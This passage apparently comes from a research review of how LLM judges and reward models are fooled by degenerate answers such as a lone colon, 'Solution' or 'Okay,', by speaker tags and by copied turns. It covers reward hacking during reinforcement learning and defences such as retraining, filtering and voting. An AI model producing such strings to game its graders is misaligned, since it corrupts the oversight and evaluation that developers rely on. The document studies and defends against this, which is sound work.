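The measures can diverge because tau depends only on the replies that people rated. Those replies came from people and dialogue systems, and probably none of them was a reversed sentence or started with "agent:". An evaluator could give full marks to every reply that was reversed or started with "agent:" without changing its tau.

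### Ties in direct and weighted scores

On DailyDialog, GPT-4o has a higher tau with direct scores but is more robust with weighted scores. Vasselli and colleagues conclude that the weighted version is more reliable, but part of the difference in robustness comes from counting ties as successes.

Suppose both versions of a reply get a direct score of 4, but the original has a weighted score of 4.2 and the tagged version 4.0. The attack succeeds with direct scores, because a tie counts as a success, but fails with weighted scores, even though the judge's probabilities are the same in both cases. If the weighted scores were swapped, the attack would succeed under either method. Breaking ties therefore lowers the success rate only when the original has the higher weighted score.

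GPT-4o strongly favours the original when the manipulation is a speaker tag. The average success rate for tags fell from 0.27 with direct scores to 0.03 with weighted ones, or from about 82 to about 9 of the 300 comparisons. If weighting had broken the ties at random, at least 40 or so successes would have remained. Unless weighting also reverses clear wins, at least 70 of the 82 successes must have been ties. GPT-4o therefore rarely gave the tagged reply a higher direct score. In most of the 82 successes, it favoured the original by too little to change the number it wrote.

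Speaker tags account for nearly all of the gap between 0.10 and 0.03. Without them, the averages would be about 0.04 for direct scores and 0.03 for weighted ones. Counting each tie as half a success would shrink the gap from 0.07 to between 0.02 and 0.04, so the rule for ties accounts for roughly half of the gap, perhaps more. The rest comes from information lost in the direct score.

A developer who ranks replies by direct scores still has to break ties. A reranker that chose between the tagged and untagged versions and broke ties at random would send the tagged one about 15% of the time.

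Ties may also explain why direct scores have the higher tau. The most common version of the coefficient is

tau-b = (C − D) / √((n − t₁)(n − t₂))

where C is the number of pairs on which the evaluator and people agree, D is the number on which they disagree, n is the number of all pairs, and t₁ and t₂ are the pairs that the evaluator and people, respectively, score as ties. Take five replies, which make ten pairs, and assume that the human ratings contain no ties. If the weighted scores put seven pairs in the same order as people do and three in the opposite order, tau-b is 0.40. Now suppose the direct scores tie four of these pairs, two from each group. That leaves five agreements and one disagreement, and tau-b rises to 4 / √(6 × 10), or 0.52. The judge hasn't become any better. It has skipped four pairs on which it was right only half the time, and the formula barely penalises it for that.

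Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) noticed this effect in *G-Eval*, where GPT-4 scored news summaries. Direct scores had a higher tau than weighted scores (0.446 compared with 0.418) but a lower Spearman correlation (0.502 compared with 0.514), so the choice of coefficient decided which method looked better. Ties may well also have raised both the tau and the attack success rate of GPT-4o's direct scores on DailyDialog.

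Other results on the two methods are mixed. Vasselli and colleagues write that direct scores consistently had a slightly higher tau on both datasets, but in their Topical-Chat results, weighted scores had a higher tau for Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5, by 0.015 at most. Weighting lowered GPT-4o's tau for groundedness on Topical-Chat from 0.533 to 0.132. *HD-Eval* (2024) reports that a method with continuous scores put sets of summaries in exactly the right order 36.7% of the time, compared with 24.8% for GPT-4's whole-number scores. But that method also used more detailed criteria and learned from human ratings how to combine them, so the continuous scale explains only part of the difference.

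### Agreement and empty answers

The gap between agreement with human verdicts and robustness is much wider among judges that check answers against a reference. For *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, five of the researchers checked 500 answers from a small language model and settled each verdict by majority vote. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Scott's pi does, to compare these verdicts with the judges'. If half of the answers were correct, a kappa of 0.88 would mean agreement on about 94% of them.

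| Judge | Kappa with humans | Master keys accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 0.81 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6 |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7 |

Llama 3 70B and Omni-Judge, a model fine-tuned to check maths answers, have the same kappa with humans, but Llama 3 accepted more than five times as many master keys. General-Verifier agreed least with humans and accepted the fewest master keys. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the one with half a billion parameters accepted master keys least often, but its kappa with humans was only 0.10.

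*Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 LLM judges and found that Llama 3 70B's scores had the highest correlation with human scores, at 0.880. A developer who picked the top judge from that ranking would get one that accepts a lone colon as the answer to most maths problems. A judge that scored every answer exactly one point higher than humans did would still correlate perfectly with them, so the 36 judges with a correlation of at least 0.80 also had to pass a test based on kappa, and 27 did. But kappa can't show how a judge treats empty answers, such as a lone colon, unless the test set contains some.

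A judge can also reject most constant answers while agreeing only moderately with experts. When Deng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark school science answers as correct or incorrect, its kappa with the expert labels was only 0.51. In the same setup, the model, using five labels, rejected over 90% of constant answers such as "Solution".

Dev and colleagues found a similar pattern in judges from 2025, though they tested very few essays. The table gives each judge's correlation with the target grades, first for essays written to match particular grades and then for paraphrased student essays.

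| Judge | Essays written to match a grade | Paraphrased essays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The judges look almost equally good in the first column but very different in the second. With only ten paraphrased essays, Claude's true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, because GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, wrote the paraphrases.

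### How the share of empty answers changes the error

A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and unreliable on empty ones because its overall error is a weighted average:

error = (1 − p) × e + p × f

The share of empty or otherwise degenerate answers is p, the error rate on ordinary answers is e, and the false positive rate on degenerate answers is f. For Qwen2.5-72B, e is 5.7% on VerifyBench and f is 66.8%. The table shows the resulting error for three judges, in per cent.

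| Share of empty answers | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7 | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| 1% | 6.3 | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 11.8 | 11.1 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 36.3 | 11.8 | 10.2 |
| 100% | 66.8 | 12.6 | 14.6 |

When 1% of the answers are empty, Qwen2.5-72B's error rises by only 0.6 points. A test with 2,000 answers has a margin of error of about one point, so it would probably not detect the increase. When half of the answers are empty, more than a third of the verdicts are wrong.

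The formula can also help a developer choose between judges. Qwen2.5-72B makes fewer mistakes than the smaller Qwen model when fewer than about 9% of the answers are empty. Above that share, the smaller model makes fewer, although it does clearly worse on an ordinary test.

These figures are only an illustration, because e and f come from different datasets. On a harder version of VerifyBench, Qwen2.5-72B's ordinary error was 21.7%, so a few empty answers would matter little by comparison. The formula also gives equal weight to wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers.

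Both p and f change during training, because the model uses accepted empty answers more often and favours the phrases that work best. Qwen2.5-72B's worst rate for a single phrase on one dataset was 90.9%. If f were that high and p were 50%, the error would be 48%. An accuracy test run before training therefore measures the judge's accuracy only on the initial mix of answers.

### Limits of the test replies

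The error formula counts every accepted reply as a mistake. That is correct for a colon in place of a maths answer, but the dialogue benchmark has no human ratings to show how far a tag or a missing full stop should lower the score. The most useful addition would be to measure the same success rate with human raters. GPT-4o's rate of 0.27 for tags would be normal if people gave the tagged and untagged replies the same score in 30% of conversations, but a serious fault if they almost never did.

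Weak human replies can also make a manipulation look more successful than it is. Both dialogue datasets include human ratings of the original replies, so a stricter test could leave out conversations where the human reply was rated poorly. It could also rank each manipulated reply among all the rated replies to the same conversation, which would show whether a stock phrase beats good replies or only poor ones.

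Vasselli and colleagues suggest that length also matters, because the longer human replies in Topical-Chat help evaluators tell relevant content from irrelevant. UniEval, Llama 2 and Mixtral share the highest success rate in the DailyDialog results above, but on Topical-Chat UniEval ties with GPT-4o for the lowest, and GPT-3.5 has the highest. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about UniEval depending on which dataset they used.

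The datasets differ in more than length, however. Topical-Chat supplies facts, and UniEval was trained on examples based on it. The LLM judges also scored groundedness on Topical-Chat, so their average includes five scores instead of four, which probably makes ties a little less common. Sorting the DailyDialog conversations by the length of the human reply and comparing the success rates would isolate the effect of length much better.

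Dev and colleagues also conclude that robustness depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's match rates varied most from test to test on the PERSUADE essays and least on HarmBench, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the reverse. The standard deviations were between 11 and 17 percentage points. With ten essays per test and a true match rate of 50%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points, so the reversal may be due to chance.

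A fixed list of changes can also miss a weakness because of the choice of a single word. If the only speaker tag in Vasselli and colleagues' benchmark had been "teacher:", from the BEA competition, GPT-4o would have appeared almost unaffected by such tags. The researchers acknowledge that their list reflects their assumptions about where evaluators are weak.

### Prompts and model versions

A result for an LLM judge applies to a particular model version and prompt. The next table shows five versions of GPT on DailyDialog, all with direct scores. The success rates are again averages over the four categories. (The 0.17 for the November version of GPT-4 falls to 0.16 if the published rate of 0.3 for one stock phrase is a misprint for 0.03.)

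| Judge | Tau | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 0.484 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 0.422 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 0.548 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 0.560 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.562 | 0.10 |

The January update to GPT-3.5 made it much more robust but lowered its agreement with people. The January update to GPT-4 slightly raised agreement but made the model less robust. GPT-4o then halved the attack success rate with almost no change in agreement (tau). A developer who checked only the correlation after each update would have missed the last two changes in robustness and misread the first. The January updates did not change the models' names, so a test report needs to include the exact version.

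The January version of GPT-3.5 has a tau of 0.422 here but had 0.508 in the earlier comparison. The prompt may explain the difference, since Vasselli and colleagues mention that GPT-3.5 did better when it was given a separate prompt for each score. However, its success rate of 0.17 matches the results for the version with the lower tau, so the earlier comparison may combine the tau from one prompt with the success rate from another.

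Prompt layout probably matters for speaker tags too. In the example that Vasselli and colleagues print, the speaker's name comes before the candidate reply, so a tagged reply would have two labels in a row, as in "Bob: agent: I was thinking about getting a soda." A prompt without the names could produce quite different results.

Prompts can have an even larger effect when a judge checks answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 87.6% of the master keys on the GSM8K problems with the standard prompt, and 0.0% when the researchers left the question out of the prompt. On the NaturalReasoning questions, the same change lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%. So a false positive rate applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and questions, and changing any of them calls for a new test.

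### Do unusual replies matter?

These tests may expose an evaluator's reliance on surface cues. UniEval provides good evidence for this, since repeating the question raised its score for 85 of 100 human replies. Shared words therefore probably raise its scores for genuine replies too, and a chatbot that often echoes the user could outscore an equally good one that doesn't. Durmus and colleagues found such an effect among real summarisation systems, where the learned metric DAE did worse than chance at ranking accurate systems that copied little.

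But a manipulated reply can succeed even when the judge does not reward the manipulation itself. GPT-4o's ties on speaker tags suggest that it is nearly indifferent to them. When Deng and colleagues examined cases in which their grader had failed to reject a constant answer, they found that it sometimes ignored the word "solution" and reconstructed a correct justification from the reference answer. That is a serious error, but the word itself did little to trigger it. The test shows that a judge fails, but finding out why takes another experiment, such as changing the reference answer.

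The opposing view is that the tests use strange inputs that competent systems hardly ever produce, so they have little bearing on how an evaluator ranks such systems. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If a share p₁ of one system's answers is empty and a share p₂ of another's, false acceptances distort the difference between their scores by

f × (p₁ − p₂)

With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and shares of 0.5% and 0.2%, the distortion is only 0.2 percentage points. With shares of 10% and 0%, the distortion is 6.7 points, enough to reverse many rankings.

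Practical evidence also suggests that a metric can rank genuine replies well even if it can be manipulated. SOME ranked real grammar-correction systems almost exactly as people did, although it scored a remark about the weather higher than any of those systems. The winner of the BEA 2023 competition chose its replies with DialogRPT, which gives a reply a higher score when almost any speaker tag is added, and human raters still preferred those replies.

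Tests with manipulated replies can also miss the errors that matter most when comparing competent systems. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 gave summaries by GPT-3.5 higher average scores than summaries by professional writers, even where human judges had preferred the writers' work. A judge could pass all 20 manipulations in the dialogue benchmark and still have this bias, because changes such as jumbled words don't test for it. The human preferences were not very reliable, however, because the annotators rarely agreed with each other.

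The weakness of this argument is that it assumes future replies will resemble the ones people rated. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges that decide whether a reply is harmful and found that high validation scores can fail to carry over to new kinds of input. On replies to plain harmful requests, one judge's accuracy was as low as 45% when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the replies and reached 58% when a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did. A change of chatbot can therefore make the validation result misleading even if nobody tampers with a reply.

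In a comparison of finished systems that nobody has optimised for the evaluator, the evaluator's agreement with human ratings of similar systems matters more than the attack success rate, as long as someone counts the empty, tagged and copied replies. Reranking is a borderline case, where the success rates that matter are those for faults the system actually produces, such as the "Teacher:" tags that GPT-3.5 sometimes added to its replies in the BEA competition.

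Manipulation tests matter much more in reinforcement learning and on public leaderboards, because training or ambitious entrants can make rare kinds of reply common. High agreement with human ratings does not justify accepting a bad result on such a test.

The tests are also directly relevant where odd replies are normal input. A program that searches chat logs for broken replies must detect stray tags and repeated questions. In a school test, some pupils will leave an answer blank or write "I don't know", so a grader's false positive rate on such answers matters from the start.

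## What makes evaluators harder to sway

Developers can retrain an evaluator, change its prompt, choose a different model, or check replies before scoring them. Retraining has the best evidence, though nearly all of it comes from yes/no judges that compare an answer with a reference. For speaker tags and copied turns in conversation, most remedies are untested proposals.

### Retraining on empty answers

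*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* also introduces Master-RM (RM stands for reward model), a judge trained to resist master keys. Its training data includes 160,000 existing examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4o mini also solved 20,000 of the questions step by step. Only the first sentence of each solution was kept, typically something like a statement that the task is to find the average of some donations, and these sentences were all labelled NO and added to the training data.

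Such sentences are on topic and sound like the start of a good solution, but they contain no answer. To reject them, a judge has to check whether the reply contains an answer. The table compares Master-RM with two judges that did not get this extra training.

| Judge | Training as a judge | Master keys accepted (%) | Worst case (%) | Kappa with humans | VerifyBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
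| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 | 89.1 |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 160,000 examples | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 | 95.0 |
| Master-RM 7B | the same plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 94.5 |
| Master-RM 32B | the same as Master-RM 7B | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.87 | 95.2 |

Multi-sub RM, an earlier judge that three of the same researchers helped build, already rejected nearly all master keys, so most of the improvement over plain Qwen2.5-7B came from ordinary examples of right and wrong answers. The 20,000 first sentences mainly helped on the NaturalReasoning questions, where they cut the average acceptance rate from 5.2% to 0.7%. Although these were full sentences, they also helped against punctuation. On the same questions, Multi-sub RM accepted a colon 11.0% of the time, compared with 2.9% for Master-RM 7B.

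The judge's agreement with humans hardly changed, although so many extra negative examples could have made it too strict. The main drawback is that the developer needs a model they can fine-tune, which rules out some commercial judges. Fine-tuning can also backfire, as it did for R1-Distill-Verifier.

The researchers tested Master-RM only on the ten master keys, not on speaker tags, copied questions, jumbled words, or a wrong answer with a master key attached. They also left open how it handles phrases near the end of a solution that suggest the writer has checked the result. They report no training run with Master-RM as the judge, so their results don't show whether it would have prevented the collapse into "Thought process:".

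### A wider search and ten training runs

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) gave Master-RM a harder test. Its program had six open models continue a prompt at the point where the answer belongs and collected likely continuations of one to seven tokens. It kept those that the same model accepted when acting as a judge. A model in training could therefore plausibly write these strings by itself. One of them was "Okay,". When it was the entire answer, Qwen3-30B, a 2025 model, accepted it on 50% to 87% of the problems, depending on the dataset.

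Li and colleagues count a problem as a failure if the judge accepts any string in the pool, which is much stricter than averaging over strings. By this measure, Master-RM failed on 9.6% of MATH problems and 8.9% of GSM8K problems. Multi-sub RM failed on 10.8% and 9.2%, so the 20,000 first sentences gave little extra protection against this larger pool. When the program attached the strings to wrong answers instead of replacing the answers, neither judge accepted any of the wrong answers, while Omni-Judge failed on 58.1% of problems.

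The team then retrained several judges on the strings they had found, using 10,000 examples for each judge. Half were correct answers in untidy formatting, labelled YES. The other half, labelled NO, included bare strings, ordinary wrong answers, and strings inside plausible solutions. When tested on strings found with other model families, Qwen3-30B's failure rate fell from 98.3% to 0.4%.

Omni-Judge's rate rose slightly, from 30.4% to 32.3%, because most of its training strings were of the same few types. The researchers sorted the strings into nine types, such as short ordinary text, labels like "Reference Answer", and imitations of the markers that separate speakers in a chat model's input. When they gave each type equal weight, the rate fell to 10.0%. The variety of the strings seems to matter more than how often they had worked. Training on ten strings spread across the types gave a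 rate of 4.0%, while training on the ten that had worked most often gave 98.2%. These figures come from single training runs, so the exact values may not be reproduced. Training on only five strings made Omni-Judge reject 16.5% of correct answers.

A second search produced 3,954 new strings, and the retrained Qwen3-30B failed on 10.3% of problems. A larger pool of strings makes failure more likely under the any-string measure, but the result suggests that a retrained judge needs new tests from time to time.

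The most useful part of the study is a set of reinforcement learning runs that trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. The small model wrote 8,000 answers per run, and the researchers called a run collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones.

| Result | Original judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| MATH: wrong answers accepted per run | 655 | 42 |
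| MATH: answers with the correct result | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| GSM8K: collapsed runs | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GSM8K: wrong answers accepted per run | 665 | 27 |
| GSM8K: answers with the correct result | 6.2% | 12.8% |

Retraining the judge therefore helped when a model was trained against it, as well as on a fixed list. But in two of the ten MATH runs with the retrained judge, the answers still shrank to fewer than 30 words on average. The experiment covers only mathematics. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model exploited the original judge less, but the judge still accepted between 96 and 191 wrong answers in each of three runs.

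General-Verifier did worst as a judge in training. All five runs collapsed, even though it had accepted fewer of the fixed "master key" phrases on average than GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-7B. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, General-Verifier often supplied one in its own explanation and then accepted it. Testing only with fixed phrases would not have revealed this fault.

### Penalising a higher score for a damaged reply

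Other reward models return a number instead of YES or NO. They learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt, where people or another model preferred one reply. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, add altered replies to this training. Their program makes a small change to a reply, for example by duplicating, deleting or swapping words, or by inserting an unrelated sentence. In simplified form, the training loss is

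loss = −log(e^s(preferred) / (e^s(preferred) + e^s(rejected))) + w × max(0, s(altered) − s(original))²

where s is the model's score and w sets the strength of the penalty. If the original scores 2.0 and the altered version 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w. If the altered version scores 2.0 or less, there is no penalty. The model therefore learns that such a change must not raise the score, but it doesn't have to lower the score for a harmless slip.

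Tamber and colleagues report that training against a single kind of attack often fails to protect against others. Combining several kinds gave better protection and improved the models' performance on ordinary data. Chatbots trained with the resulting reward models showed less reward hacking. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores added little robustness, so the researchers left it out of the combination.

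This is the closest match to the ungrammatical replies in the dialogue benchmark, but it doesn't cover speaker tags or copied turns. The team did train search models not to rank an irrelevant passage above a relevant one just because the irrelevant one contains a copy of the query. The same idea could work for chatbot replies that repeat the question, but the team did not apply it to reward models.

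*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, instead of fixed alterations, to find replies that a reward model overrates, and adds them to the model's training data. It reports that the retrained reward models are harder to exploit and produce better chatbots. This kind of search can find faults that nobody thought to list, but it needs more computing power than a program that swaps words.

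### Leaving out the question

A much easier remedy is to remove the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the candidate answer and the reference. This should help if the judge has been solving the problem itself. The table shows the average percentage of master keys that two judges accepted.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
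|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 6.1 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 2.3 |

Withholding the question from the judge helps greatly on mathematics, but Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the master keys on NaturalReasoning. Reference answers there are often long and may reveal enough about the question for the judge to reason about it anyway. Some failures also don't show up in the averages. Even without the question, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Solution" for 22.2% of MATH problems.

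A developer can leave the question out of the judge's prompt when the reference answer makes sense alone, as with "12" or "3x/2". The question has to stay when it determines what counts as the same answer. If a multiple-choice question has the reference "B" and the candidate writes "Paris", the judge needs the list of options to tell whether they match. Leaving out the question doesn't work for conversation, because a judge can't assess a reply's relevance without seeing what the other person said.

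*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* doesn't report how accurately the judges assessed genuine answers when the question was left out of the prompt, so some of the improvement could come from judges rejecting more answers of every kind. A developer should test the shorter prompt on correct answers before using it. Adding a warning to the prompt is unlikely to be enough, since the standard prompt already includes an instruction to answer NO if a solution is unclear or incomplete.

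### Step-by-step judging and voting

Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before the verdict, and taking a majority vote over several attempts, can make judges more accurate when there is no reference answer. The researchers tested this combination on master keys, with five votes per answer. The overall figures for the two Llama judges under this setup were calculated from the published results for each phrase.

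| Judge | All datasets, direct verdict (%) | All datasets, reasoning and votes (%) | GSM8K, direct verdict (%) | GSM8K, reasoning and votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 50.9 | 87.6 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 40.4 | 12.8 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 96.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 41.5 | 79.1 | 77.9 |

The overall rate fell for three of the four judges but more than tripled for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-72B improved most on the multi-subject questions, where its rate dropped from 51.4% to 5.3%, but it got worse on GSM8K.

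The results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest a reason. Its rate rose by 75 points on GSM8K, whose problems it can usually solve, but only from 3.9% to 4.2% on AIME. When it can write out its reasoning, the judge may solve an easy problem, find that its own result matches the reference, and answer YES. General-Verifier made a similar mistake when it supplied missing answers in its own explanations.

Voting cannot correct an error that a judge makes most of the time. If each attempt accepts a particular empty answer with probability q, and the attempts are independent, a majority of five accepts it with probability

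10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

If a judge gives a certain verdict with probability q on each of five independent attempts, the majority gives that verdict about 6% of the time when q = 0.2 and about 94% when q = 0.8. In the experiment, voting probably neither helped nor hurt much, because the judges ran at a low temperature and their five attempts would often have been similar. The experiment did not test reasoning and voting separately. Using both also takes much more computation, since the judge writes five explanations instead of a single word.

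### Larger and smaller judges

A larger model is not necessarily safer. Among seven Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, the smallest accepted the fewest master keys, but its verdicts were nearly useless on genuine answers. False positives rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The 14-billion model looks like the best compromise, and its agreement with humans (a kappa of 0.88) was the same as that of the two largest models.

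The researchers offer a tentative explanation for this pattern:

- 0.5 billion: the model compares the texts literally and rejects anything that looks different.
- 1.5 and 3 billion: it notices rough similarities in meaning but can't check details, so it says YES too often.
- 7 and 14 billion: it can compare the answers precisely.
- 32 and 72 billion: it tends to solve the problem itself and compare the reference with its own result.

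The large effect of removing the question fits the last point. The rest is mostly conjecture, and the pattern may be specific to Qwen2.5. Llama 3 accepted most master keys at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. In Li and colleagues' tests, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 accepted at least one of the ten keys for about 72% of problems, averaged over four datasets, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did so for about 61%. Training appears to matter more than size, since Master-RM 7B and plain Qwen2.5-7B have the same number of parameters.

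More expensive judges are not necessarily more reliable either. Dev and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick tended to be the most reliable of their judges at a fraction of the others' cost, although their samples were very small.

### Checks before scoring

A program can remove some simple manipulations before the evaluator sees the reply. Stripping "teacher:" from the start of a reply, for example, makes the tagged and untagged versions identical, so the tag can't affect the score. The winners of the BEA competition did this, but nobody appears to have measured how often such programs miss a tag or delete real text. A rule that removes any single word followed by a colon would also delete "Warning:" from "Warning: the plate is hot".

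Rejecting copies is similarly easy. The program compares the reply with the previous turn and any supplied text, ignoring capitals and punctuation and making an exception for greetings. If a copied question comes before a good answer, the program can remove the question and score the rest. He et al. recommended rejecting copies in translation, but there seem to be no published measurements for conversation.

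Checking for empty replies is better supported. In Li and colleagues' training runs with the original Qwen3-30B, 88% of the wrong answers that the judge accepted were empty. One line of code would have blocked them, although the model might then have learned another way to fool the judge. Requiring a minimum length is riskier, because "12" can be a full answer to a maths problem and "Yes" a full reply in a conversation.

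Li and colleagues also estimated the effect of a stricter filter by removing every string that contained an unusual symbol, a speaker marker, an answer label, or a word such as "correct". Omni-Judge's failure rate dropped from 30.4% to 1.4%, but Qwen3-30B's dropped only from 98.3% to 94.5%. Ordinary text such as "Okay," passes this filter, so filtering can replace retraining for some judges but not others.

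Filters can also hide a fault in the chatbot. If a program silently removes "user:" from replies before scoring, the developer may never notice that customers still see it. The program should therefore count what it removes, and the same text should be removed from the replies customers receive.

### Constant replies as a routine test

Developers can score a few constant replies whenever they change the judge, the prompt or the questions, as Baladón and colleagues did with "Hello" and "Cucumber". This doesn't protect the judge by itself, but testing ten phrases on 30 questions takes only 300 short calls. If a judge accepts one of the phrases 10% of the time, the chance of missing this on all 30 questions is 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4%. Developers need more questions to catch rarer errors.

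During training, the list should also include the model's own most frequent replies. After the training run that collapsed in the master key study, the model answered 94% of new questions with "Thought Process:". Counting identical replies would have revealed the problem without a judge.

### Combining evaluators

Two evaluators with different weaknesses can be harder to manipulate together than either is alone. In Vasselli and Watanabe's 2024 test, a reply with the tag "agent:" scored at least as high as the original in 67% of conversations with GPT-4 but only 8% with UniEval. For a copied turn, the rates were 1% with GPT-4 and 67% with UniEval. If a manipulated reply had to score at least as high as the original on both evaluators, it could succeed in at most 8% of conversations with the tag and 1% with the copied turn. These limits follow from the published rates, but nobody has tested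 the combination. It would also leave a pair undecided when the evaluators rank the two replies differently.

Requiring two yes/no judges to approve an answer helps more when their errors don't overlap. GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of master keys and Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6%. Both would accept only 1.8% if their errors were independent, but 12.6% if GPT-4o accepted every key that Qwen2.5-7B did. Requiring two approvals also means rejecting more correct answers. Dev and colleagues had judges assess 16 records of AI agents with an added violation and 16 corrected ones. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five violations and wrongly flagged one corrected record, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two and wrongly flagged four. Together they might catch more violations but raise more false alarms.

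*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports that earlier studies found that averaging or otherwise combining several reward models slows reward hacking but does not prevent it. A system in training can still learn to produce replies that all of the models overrate.

A dialogue metric can also use a human reply as a benchmark. *RADE* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reads the conversation, a human reply and the candidate, then scores both replies. Unlike BLEU, it can give the candidate a high score when the two replies say different things. On everyday, emotional and personal conversations, its correlations with human ratings were 0.60, 0.86 and 0.47, compared with 0.46, 0.40 and 0.31 for UniEval. But RADE was trained on ratings of the same kinds of conversation, and Shi and colleagues did not test it on manipulated replies. It also needs a human-written reply for every conversation, and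 the master keys show that a judge given a reference can still accept an empty answer.
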